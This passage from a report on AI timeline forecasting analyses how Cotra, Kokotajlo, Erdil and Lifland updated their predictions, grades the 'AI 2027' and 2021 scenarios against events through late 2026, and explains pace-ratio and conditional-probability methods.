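0.16 × 0.9 ÷ (0.16 × 0.9 + 0.24 × 0.8) ≈ 43%

which is three points above what the assistant achieved alone. Here 0.16 and 0.24 are the shares of futures with the assistant in which AGI does and doesn't come by 2030. To catch the overlap, the forecaster has to estimate the chance of each new stage given the ones that have already arrived, separately for futures with and without AGI. Failures can share a cause as well. A chip shortage that delays five stages is closer to one piece of bad news than to five.

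Time horizons on METR's tasks doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with about every 185 days in 2024. Greenblatt thought the data were consistent with a single bump from OpenAI's o3 model, followed by progress closer to the historical average. If so, a series of models that all scored above the old trend would mostly be repeated evidence of that one bump.

The later update he described for Redwood Research was also moderate by this standard. It raised his probability of automated AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to just under 30%. If he had treated three of the models that beat his expectations as independent surprises, each doubling his odds, he would have reached 59%.

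### Stages out of order

The participants in the 2023 dialogue gave their credences for each stage on the assumption that all the earlier stages had happened. If stage 4 happened without stage 2, none of those credences would apply. Using the stage 4 credence anyway would count stage 2 as evidence even though it had not happened.

Stages arriving in an unexpected order can also show that a supposed prerequisite was unnecessary. Suppose a forecaster lowered their forecast because shopping assistants hadn't arrived, thinking that AI would need to master errands before it could do a programmer's work. If AI then does that work first, the forecaster should undo the reduction, except for any part that other reasons support.

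Cotra saw this reversal about a year after the dialogue. She had expected an AI assistant that could book flights, reserve restaurants and shop for simple goods well enough that she would use it. She thought it would appear around the time AI could do half-hour coding tasks, and before AI could do tasks of more than an hour. The coding abilities came first, and AI agents were still useless to her.

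### Why Cotra and Kokotajlo read one absence differently

By then, AI was improving about twice as fast as Cotra had expected on the agent tests she had helped to fund. She told Habryka and colleagues that this was the main reason her timelines had become substantially shorter. The gains also seemed mostly real to her, because friends who used AI regularly were getting useful work from agents on tasks that would have taken them between a few minutes and an hour. She was less sure that the gains were real, since programmers seemed to benefit far more than everyone else.

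She described her new timelines as close to those of a reader who had placed himself about halfway between her 2023 view and Kokotajlo's, using the geometric mean. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years and hers was 13, so the geometric mean is about 7 years, or roughly 2031. She wrote that if she had seen both the faster benchmarks and the assistants, her timelines would have been the same as Kokotajlo's, with a median of 2027. By this rough measure, the absence of the assistants kept her median about four years later than his.

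Kokotajlo replied that he had never predicted working assistants of this kind for 2024. In his 2021 story, the age of the AI assistant begins in 2026. He expected useful assistants a year or two before superintelligence, so their absence three years before his median date was roughly what he would have predicted. He also expected AI to remain unreliable until after it had greatly accelerated its own development. He thought AI would probably ace research benchmarks and write papers by itself by the end of 2025, but that the papers would be buggy and mostly unimportant. He thought companies might need two more years before they could rely on AI to do the research.

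The table applies the formula for absence to three forecasters to show how much this matters. All three start with a 20% credence in AGI by 2027 and think there is a 30% chance of working assistants in 2024 if AGI isn't coming by 2027. They differ only in how likely they think those assistants are if AGI is coming by 2027. The figures are invented, but their order follows Cotra's description of where she, Kokotajlo and many other people stood.

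| View | Chance of assistants in 2024 if AGI comes by 2027 | Credence if they arrive | Credence if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2027 almost requires them | 90% | 43% | 3% |
| Something like Cotra's | 60% | 33% | 13% |
| Something like Kokotajlo's | 35% | 23% | 19% |

Kokotajlo's view is consistent only if he would also have been unimpressed had the assistants arrived. His 2023 answers don't quite fit that. Stage 2 of his scenario has a popular general-purpose assistant in the third quarter of 2024, and its arrival would have raised his credence in AGI by 2027 from 50% to 65%. If he gave that stage a 30% chance, its absence should have lowered his credence to about 44%. He may have thought the stage less likely than that, since the scenario ran about a year ahead of his median. The stage also describes writing and coding more than shopping, so the two kinds of assistant are not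 quite the same.

Other news may have hidden a small fall. Kokotajlo said that benchmark results in 2024 had been better than he expected, but big new models had been slower to appear. His median stayed at 2027. Erdil also reported mixed evidence. AI companies' revenue had grown much faster than he expected, but AI's ability to stay coherent over long tasks had only improved on trend. He shortened his median for automating all remote jobs from 40 years to 30.

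Assistants could also be late for reasons that have little to do with AI research. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss Narayanan's idea that the outside world limits how fast such products can improve. Developers of a travel-booking agent can't learn from its failures until it fails in real conditions, and people may not want to be the test subjects. An AI company can, however, test a coding agent on its own staff. If the need for real-world testing is the main obstacle, assistants would be late whether or not AGI was near, so their absence would be weak evidence about when AGI will arrive.

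Cotra also took seriously the sceptics' argument that AI was too unreliable for people to use widely, and that its effects on research and industry would therefore take much longer than she thought. She had once been more dismissive of it, but it now matched her own experience. In the same exchange, a commenter who thought unreliability was the main reason for the delay expected it to add at most one or two decades, and someone who replied to him expected one to five years.

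### What Cotra's later forecasts added

In December 2024, Cotra recorded forecasts for the end of 2025 in a survey by Sage, a forecasting organisation. She later reported in Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about nearly every benchmark and much too pessimistic about revenue, the reverse of the pattern she had noticed a year earlier. She had expected the leading AI companies' combined annualised revenue (December's revenue times 12) to grow from about $4.5 billion to $17 billion, but it reached about $30.5 billion.

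The size of that surprise depends on the starting figure. A friend who looked into it estimated revenue at the end of 2024 to be about $6.4 billion. If Cotra had applied the same growth rate to that number, she would have forecast about $24 billion and missed by much less. A forecaster should check a disputed baseline before treating a surprise like this as evidence of faster adoption.

The revenue also gives some reason to doubt that the absence of assistants meant people found little use for AI. Customers were paying for it on a large scale, even though Cotra could not yet have it do her shopping. Revenue would have been a better stage for measuring real-world use, because it includes spending by every kind of customer.

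Her forecasts for 2026 show that a surprise about one stage can barely change the forecast for the outcome. In January, her median forecast for the longest time horizon METR would report by the end of the year was 24 hours. By March, after the result for Claude Opus 4.6, she expected more than 100 hours on tasks like METR's. Yet in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she still put the probability that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of the year at 10%, as she had in January. Other forecasters had told her in the meantime that 10% seemed a bit high, and the new evidence made it seem right to her again. She still thought that automating research would require much better judgement and creativity, which time horizons on software tasks do not measure.

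By August she thought that AI was reaching the milestones in her ten forecasts 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Mathematics was well ahead, while logistics, the category closest to her missing assistants, was roughly on schedule. She did not think she should automatically raise her probabilities for the most extreme outcomes, because she had chosen the tasks partly for being easy to specify, and such tasks are also easier for AI. That is a good reason to discount their early arrival. But if AI was likely to manage these tasks early whether or not research automation was close, a year in which it failed at them would have been strong evidence of slow progress, and she would have had to lower her forecasts accordingly.

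## How published scenarios have fared

Three of Kokotajlo's scenarios are now old enough to grade. By November 2026, the last year covered by *What 2026 looks like* was almost over, every date in the 2023 scenario had passed, and *AI 2027* was 19 months old. Erdil's 2023 sketch of a slower world is a useful comparison.

### The 2021 story

Scott Alexander, who had just co-written *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo "got it all right" in his 2021 post, but then listed several things Kokotajlo got wrong. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) went through the post with Kokotajlo year by year. The table combines the two accounts.

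| Prediction | Date in the post | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI revenue is high enough to recoup training costs within about a year | 2023 | OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $2 billion by the end of 2023, when training a top model cost over $100 million |
| The US restricts chip exports to China | Mid-2024 | Late 2022 |
| The chip shortage eases | 2024 | It got worse, and nearly all the new chip factories were late |
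| AI propaganda spreads, and political groups split into separate online worlds | 2024–2026 | Much less than predicted |
| Companies let models work for longer, in groups, instead of just making them bigger | 2025 | Largely correct |
| AI plays Diplomacy as well as human experts | 2025 | Late 2022, against people who didn't know they were playing an AI |
| The age of the AI assistant begins | 2026 | Correct, in Kokotajlo's view |

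He was right about the order of the main technical steps, from models that predict text to chatbots, models that reason in writing, and then agents. He wrongly had developers make agents by training language models on games, when real developers built practice tasks in mathematics, coding and web research. His predictions about politics were the weakest.

Readers who know what happened tend to remember a scenario's correct predictions, such as models working for longer, and forget the wrong ones, such as separate online worlds. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* avoided this by scoring every claim. It found that the scenario was less accurate for later years but got the overall pace right. The scores were subjective, and the evaluator changed several after showing them to Lifland.

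Readers are also more likely to remember the scenarios that proved accurate. Suppose 20 people had written stories like this one, each with a 5% chance of doing this well by luck. The chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, and people would still be discussing that one. Kokotajlo told Collier that he worked out the obvious next step from the technology of 2021 and "kind of got lucky with nailing the exact years". If so, the order of events is better evidence of skill than the dates are. It would also help to know how many well-informed people in 2021 expected the same things.

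When asked how much his record should count, Kokotajlo said "certainly not zero, but not infinite either". *AI 2027* is a fairer test of his skill, because people already considered him a good forecaster before anyone knew how it would turn out. He pointed out that the scenario covers fewer years than the 2021 post but more technological change, so it may be harder to get right.

### The six stages of 2023

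| Stage | Date in the scenario | State of affairs by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A better model that can operate a computer | Q1 2024 | Happened, about seven months late |
| 2. A popular assistant that works in the background | Q3 2024 | Happened for programmers, about a year late |
| 3. A bigger model that plays some games decently on the first try | Q1 2025 | The bigger model was on time; the wording on games is too vague to judge |
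| 4. A constantly learning assistant that millions treat as a coworker | Q3 2025 | The productivity claims came months late; the rest is missing or can't be judged |
| 5. AI does basically all the research at its company | Q1 2026 | Has not happened |
| 6. Superintelligent AGI | Q3 2026 | Has not happened |

Stage 1 required a model that could read a screenshot and respond with keystrokes and mouse clicks. Anthropic released one in October 2024. Outsiders can't tell whether it was bigger than GPT-4, because Anthropic and OpenAI keep the sizes of their models secret.

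The best candidate for stage 2 is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) quotes a September 2025 statement that Claude Code was earning over $500 million a year and that its usage had grown more than tenfold in three months. OpenAI's more general ChatGPT agent came out in July 2025 and struggled to find users. Kokotajlo's stage 2 involves one assistant for both documents and code, so a reader who gives most weight to documents would date the stage later.

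OpenAI's February 2025 release of GPT-4.5, probably the largest model until then, fits the first half of stage 3. The second half can't be clearly judged because "some video games" and "decently" are too vague.

Whether stage 4 has been reached depends on its wording. It mentions claims that researchers at AI companies are about twice as productive. By February 2026, Anthropic had surveyed its technical staff, whose median answer was that AI doubled their coding speed, so such claims had appeared within about half a year of the stage's date. But a METR study measured a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times among developers. METR considered this an underestimate because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. This report's stricter version of the stage requires a trial inside a leading AI company and is still unresolved. Continual learning seems not to have arrived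 on time, since Kokotajlo told Collier in 2026 that it was still to come.

A reader who reviewed the dialogue of Habryka and colleagues in early 2025 thought the scenario was substantially more bullish than what had happened in 2024, "but not by a huge amount". That still seems fair. In the scenario, stage 5 comes 18 months after stage 2. If stage 2 arrived in September 2025, the same gap would put stage 5 in March 2027, so the delay may stay at about a year throughout. That would fit Kokotajlo's preference for adding a fixed number of years to a forecast better than Erdil's for multiplying it, but stage 5 has not happened yet.

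The forecast of "AGI by 2027" has almost certainly failed if it meant by the start of 2027, but it is too early to judge if it meant by the end of that year.

### Erdil's median world

In a dialogue with Habryka and colleagues, Erdil said that AI might win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in five years. He also said that individual AI labs might earn about $30 billion a year in ten years. Both happened much sooner. OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-medal scores in July 2025, 20 months after the dialogue.

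OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion at the end of 2025. In August 2026, Reuters reported, citing a source, that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July. A growing company's annualised revenue is higher than what it earned over the past twelve months, but a lab still passed Erdil's figure in under three years. Progress was three times as fast as he expected on the IMO and more than three and a half times as fast on revenue.

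His predictions that can be checked so far were therefore much less accurate than Kokotajlo's. But he offered both figures as rough illustrations. His main claim was that the AI systems of 2030 would be valuable but unable to do everything an engineer does, and that the AI industry of 2033 would resemble today's technology industry without transforming the economy. Those dates are still years away, and a forecaster who was wrong about how soon AI would win medals and earn money can still be right that it can't replace most workers.

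### The video-game test

Erdil's main doubt was about transfer. He had agreed to move substantially towards Cotra's view if, in 2025, an AI trained on other kinds of game could play a first-person shooter decently after about an hour. Nobody demonstrated this that year.

The closest result came the following year on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small, unfamiliar games that come without instructions. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports that the best AI score was 0.5% when the games were released in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. With software that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's memory, Astra scored 99.9%.

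These results show an AI learning games it has not seen before, which is the ability Cotra had in mind. They fall short of her test in three ways:

- The games are simple puzzles played in turns. A first-person shooter happens in real time and in three dimensions, so an AI that can work out the rules of a puzzle might still play it badly.
- Cotra specified what the AI had trained on. OpenAI could have trained Astra on many games resembling those in ARC-AGI-3, in which case the score is weaker evidence of transfer. A rise from 0.5% to 62.7% in less than six months is consistent with either explanation.
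- Astra's score depends heavily on the software around it. Erdil might reasonably give less weight to an ability that needs such support.

Progress on ordinary video games has been slower. Cotra reported in Planned Obsolescence that Claude Opus 4.7 needed about 112,000 steps to finish *Pokémon Red*, a game that thousands of web pages explain in detail. The test should probably be marked as partly met, and late. To settle it, a developer would have to leave one genre out of the training data, say so publicly, and let outsiders time the AI on a game from that genre.

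Erdil's most recent published forecasts predate these results. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives his 2025 median for when US economic growth will exceed 5% a year as 30 to 35 years or more away. His 2023 median of 40 years was for automating remote jobs, so the two can't be compared directly, but the 2025 forecast suggests that the early progress had not brought his view close to Cotra's.

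### The pace ratio for *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* graded its own 2025 predictions in February 2026. Each numerical prediction received an estimated *pace ratio*, which is actual progress since publication divided by the progress in the scenario. A ratio of 1 means that progress is matching the scenario's pace.

The scenario has AI's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems, rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best real score was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, or 0.19 of the predicted progress on a linear scale. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, higher than the $18 billion in the scenario. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than the scenario's fictional company. Computing power grew mostly at the predicted pace, except perhaps for the largest single training run.

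AI Futures Project combined the results by averaging the predictions within each category and then averaging the categories. This gave between 58% and 66%, depending on the method, and the group settled on roughly 65%. Weighting all 15 predictions equally would have produced a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group rejected equal weighting because seven of the predictions were about computing power, while most of its uncertainty is about how capable AI will become with a given amount of computing power. That reason is sensible, but the choice of weighting affects the result as much as any of the measurements.

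Some of the individual ratios are also unreliable. METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate advanced at 1.04 times the pace of a central forecast from the authors' 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of their published line, which contained an error. The speed-up of AI research was behind pace mainly because they had lowered their estimate of its early-2025 level. The SWE-bench result may reflect flaws in the test more than the abilities of AI. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that it had checked 138 of the 500 problems and that at least 59% of those had tests that rejected correct solutions. If so, at least 16% of the whole set is faulty, and the scenario's 85% was slightly more than a model would be likely to score without cheating.

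The forecasters found that most of their descriptions of 2025 had held up, including that agents would be impressive but unreliable and that few people would use them outside coding. They had expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but later estimated the actual lead at zero to two months.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) graded the scenario again in August 2026, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They put progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, depending on which measures they used and how they averaged them, and Kokotajlo used 75%. The section on early 2026, about the automation of coding, was close to what happened, but the section on mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", was not, because China had apparently not merged its AI projects or made acquiring computing power an overriding priority.

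The authors' biggest numerical error was in predicting how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem. They wondered whether they had chosen a poor measure, since AI seemed much more prominent to them than a year before. A reader objected that their impression came from the kind of people who follow AI, and that the survey was more trustworthy. One of the authors agreed that readers should trust the survey without other evidence, but added that public awareness has no bearing on how fast AI improves and perhaps doesn't belong in a measure of pace.

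### Turning the ratio into a date

If the rest of the story unfolds at the same pace as the part so far, then

new date = publication date + (scenario date − publication date) ÷ pace ratio

*AI 2027* came out in April 2025, and its run from automated coding to superintelligence takes up 2027, from 21 to 33 months after publication. If events move at 65% of the scenario's pace, dividing both figures by 0.65 gives about 32 and 51 months, so the run would last from December 2027 to June 2029.

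| Pace ratio | Automated coding (start of 2027 in the scenario) | Superintelligence (end of 2027 in the scenario) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 60% | March 2028 | November 2029 |

The formula assumes that every step moves at the same pace relative to the scenario. But revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, while SWE-bench scores were far behind. The average is useful only if the slow and fast measures matter about equally for later progress.

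It also assumes that the pace won't change. AI Futures Project expected computing power and the number of researchers to grow more slowly in future. After allowing for this, it projected that the period from automated coding to superintelligence would instead run from mid-2028 to mid-2030. On the other hand, the ratio is an average since publication, so it responds slowly when progress speeds up. The estimates of 65% at the end of 2025 and 75% by mid-August 2026 imply a pace of about 87% in between, but only roughly, because they used different sets of predictions.

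The assumption is weakest once AI speeds up its own development. In February and August 2026, the speed-up of AI research was one of the measures furthest behind the scenario. Then METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level the scenario reaches five months later. The measure had gone from well behind the scenario to ahead of it in less than three months. Part of that change must come from better information, because nobody had published an outside estimate like this before.

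### Critics and replies

Some of the harshest criticism came when events seemed to be falling behind the scenario. In November 2025, Marcus called it a work of fiction in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* and said that AGI was not coming in 2027. He presented Kokotajlo's later forecast as an admission of this. Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two years, from 2028 when the scenario came out to around 2030.

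The authors added a note to *AI 2027* that month, saying that 2027 had been their mode, not their median. AI Futures Project later conceded that it had not displayed its old medians or new mode very prominently, which helps explain why newspapers had confused the two. Marcus was right that the scenario as a whole was improbable, and its authors agreed, but that improbability alone is little evidence of when AGI will arrive.

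Readers of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the authors' self-assessment, had more specific complaints. One asked how anyone could check that the leading company was zero to two months ahead when the authors had not named it. Another said the qualitative predictions were graded less rigorously than the numerical ones. The criticism is fair, because the authors wrote the story, chose the measures and made judgements like "seems correct" themselves. An outside panel could grade the same predictions without knowing what the authors thought of them.

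Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026) argues that the scenario and METR's trend both greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research. It uses data on how staff at OpenAI and Google work with AI. Between June and October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than the scenario predicts. Naam thinks forecasters relied on tests that a computer can mark, which leave out the messier parts of the job.

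His evidence doesn't directly contradict METR's estimate. He had little data from Anthropic, the company METR studied, and he measured the length of tasks, not the overall speed of progress. A company could speed up its research a lot by giving AI thousands of short tasks. But if AI still can't do long ones, the acceleration should level off before AI can replace the researchers. The length of the real tasks AI does at Anthropic would therefore be worth tracking.

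### What moved Kokotajlo and Lifland

The table shows each forecaster's median date for an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The April 2026 figures are approximate because the authors said only that these medians had moved earlier by about 1.5 years.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reasons they gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | |
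| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Kokotajlo broadly agreed with Greenblatt; Lifland corrected his model and took account of a METR trial in which AI slowed programmers down |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Kokotajlo saw events falling behind the scenario; Lifland had early results from a new model |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | Forecasts made with the finished model |
| April 2026 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2033 | Faster growth in time horizons and the quality of Claude Opus 4.6 |
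| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | New methods of predicting when AI will automate coding |

Kokotajlo's forecast date moved about two and a half years later between April 2025 and January 2026, then about a year and a half earlier by April 2026. Much of the change in Lifland's forecast in 2025 came from repairing or replacing his model. Someone who saw only his dates might have concluded that AI progress over nine months had been slow enough to move his forecast three and a half years later.

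The causes of the April 2026 revision are harder to separate. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo moved his median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because METR had changed how it measures time horizons and partly because new AI systems had kept up the fast trend. He also lowered his estimate of the time horizon that automated coding requires, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes about 1.6 doublings, which at his estimate of four months per doubling accounts for roughly six months of the change, or about a third. Although Opus 4.6 prompted this cut, it was a new judgement about what the milestone requires, and another forecaster could accept the same evidence and still require three years.

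In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also announced that its authors' forecasts would from then on assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Previously, only some of them had assumed this. Forecasts that ignore government intervention usually give earlier dates, so anyone comparing an August forecast with a previous one should allow for the change.

In August, Kokotajlo was struck that three methods, based on time horizons, coding speed and revenue, gave nearly the same date for automated coding, and he took this as a reason for more confidence. The authors mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing their inputs, but they admitted they could have favoured numbers that confirmed their existing views. The pace ratio of 75% gave a date in mid-2027, and Kokotajlo moved his forecast one month earlier to reflect it.

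Less than three months later, METR's report changed the forecasts far more. The authors now all expect that, unless someone deliberately slows development, an AI company will reach the point in 2027 where it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Before the report, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this a 50% chance before 2029. They put the chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

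This update came mostly from news about the world. Even Kokotajlo's August model had given less than a 4% chance to AI speeding up progress that much by November. The news also exposed a fault in the model, though Lifland and colleagues could not say with confidence what it was. In February they had put studies of how much AI speeds up research first on their list of measures to watch, so they had at least identified a relevant measure.

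The evidence for such a large change is still limited. It concerns one company, and METR would not have been surprised by any acceleration between 1.3 and 3 times. If the true figure were 1.3 and the same share were due to AI, AI would be making progress only about 1.2 times as fast. The authors checked their conclusion with several simple projections, most of which pointed to 2027 and one to mid-2028. But most of these projections start from METR's estimate or from Anthropic's reports about itself, so they aren't independent of one another. The authors published quickly and said the modelling might contain errors.

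Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, considers their forecast too confident and puts the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. He thinks many people had not believed what the companies were saying about their own progress, and were now correcting for that. If he is right, some of the movement should have happened in earlier months, and the authors were partly wrong to keep their dates steady in August.

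Lifland's record shows that a lesson from a forecast can go out of date within months. In 2025 his model predicted an AI that could replace the best programmers by December 2028, but he forecast 2030 to allow for unknown errors. In August 2026 he was glad he had chosen the later date, because it looked more accurate. By November he expected AI to replace both the best programmers and researchers by the end of 2027.

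METR's report also brought Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for automated research together at 2027, which years of discussion had not done. In August, a reader had pointed out that their medians were no closer than before and asked which milestones would resolve the difference. Lifland agreed that the situation was somewhat concerning, but neither of them named a milestone.

### How other forecasters did on 2025

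Kokotajlo and Lifland are only two people, and they were grading their own scenario. Epoch AI reviewed a larger set of forecasts for the end of 2025, from the 421-person survey that Cotra took part in. About half of the participants expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

| Question | Level when people forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
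| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, annualised | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

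The starting levels for some tests reflect a late update to the survey, which not everyone saw. The RE-Bench result covers only five of its seven tasks.

Like *AI 2027*, these forecasters overestimated SWE-bench scores and public concern and underestimated revenue, though *AI 2027* underestimated revenue only slightly. Kokotajlo's 2021 post also predicted too much political upheaval and too few users. It had hundreds of millions of people talking to chatbots in 2026, and he now counts billions. Writers and forecasters who follow AI closely seem to expect public alarm too early and to underestimate how readily people will use and pay for the technology.

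The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster correctly thought the ratings for cybersecurity and for AI acting autonomously were more likely than not to rise. The rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons also rose, though the median forecaster had given that only a 30% chance. Many forecasters had focused on whether AI could invent a new kind of threat, but the rating would also rise if AI gave meaningful help to someone with basic training.

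People who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The group with longer timelines did slightly better, which could easily be chance. Epoch AI suggests that some people may have long timelines because they think benchmarks are weaker evidence of how close AI is to replacing workers, not because they expect slow progress on benchmarks. It describes this as a crucial difference between Lifland and Erdil. They could both predict a year's scores correctly and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive.
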